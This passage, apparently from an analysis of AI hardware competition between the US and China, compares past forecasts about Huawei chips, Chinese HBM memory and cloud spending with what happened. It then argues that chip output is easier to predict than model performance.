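Forecasts about hardware have been more accurate, though not always.

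| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025: Huawei makes under 3% of Nvidia's compute in 2026, or 4% on generous assumptions | Epoch AI's estimates imply 3% to 4% |
| McGuire, December 2025: Huawei has no chip stronger than the H200 until late 2027 | Huawei now expects that chip in early 2027 |
| *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, January 2026: Chinese companies plan to ship HBM3 memory by 2026 | No Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November |
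| Goldman Sachs, cited by McGuire: spending by China's large cloud companies stays largely flat to 2027 | Tencent's quarterly capital spending rose more than sixfold in a year |

Chip output is easier to predict than model performance because it depends on factories and machines that take years to build, while a model can improve suddenly when a laboratory finds a better method or learns one from a competitor. A forecast of the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2028 is therefore safer than any estimate, derived from that ratio, of the American lead in months.
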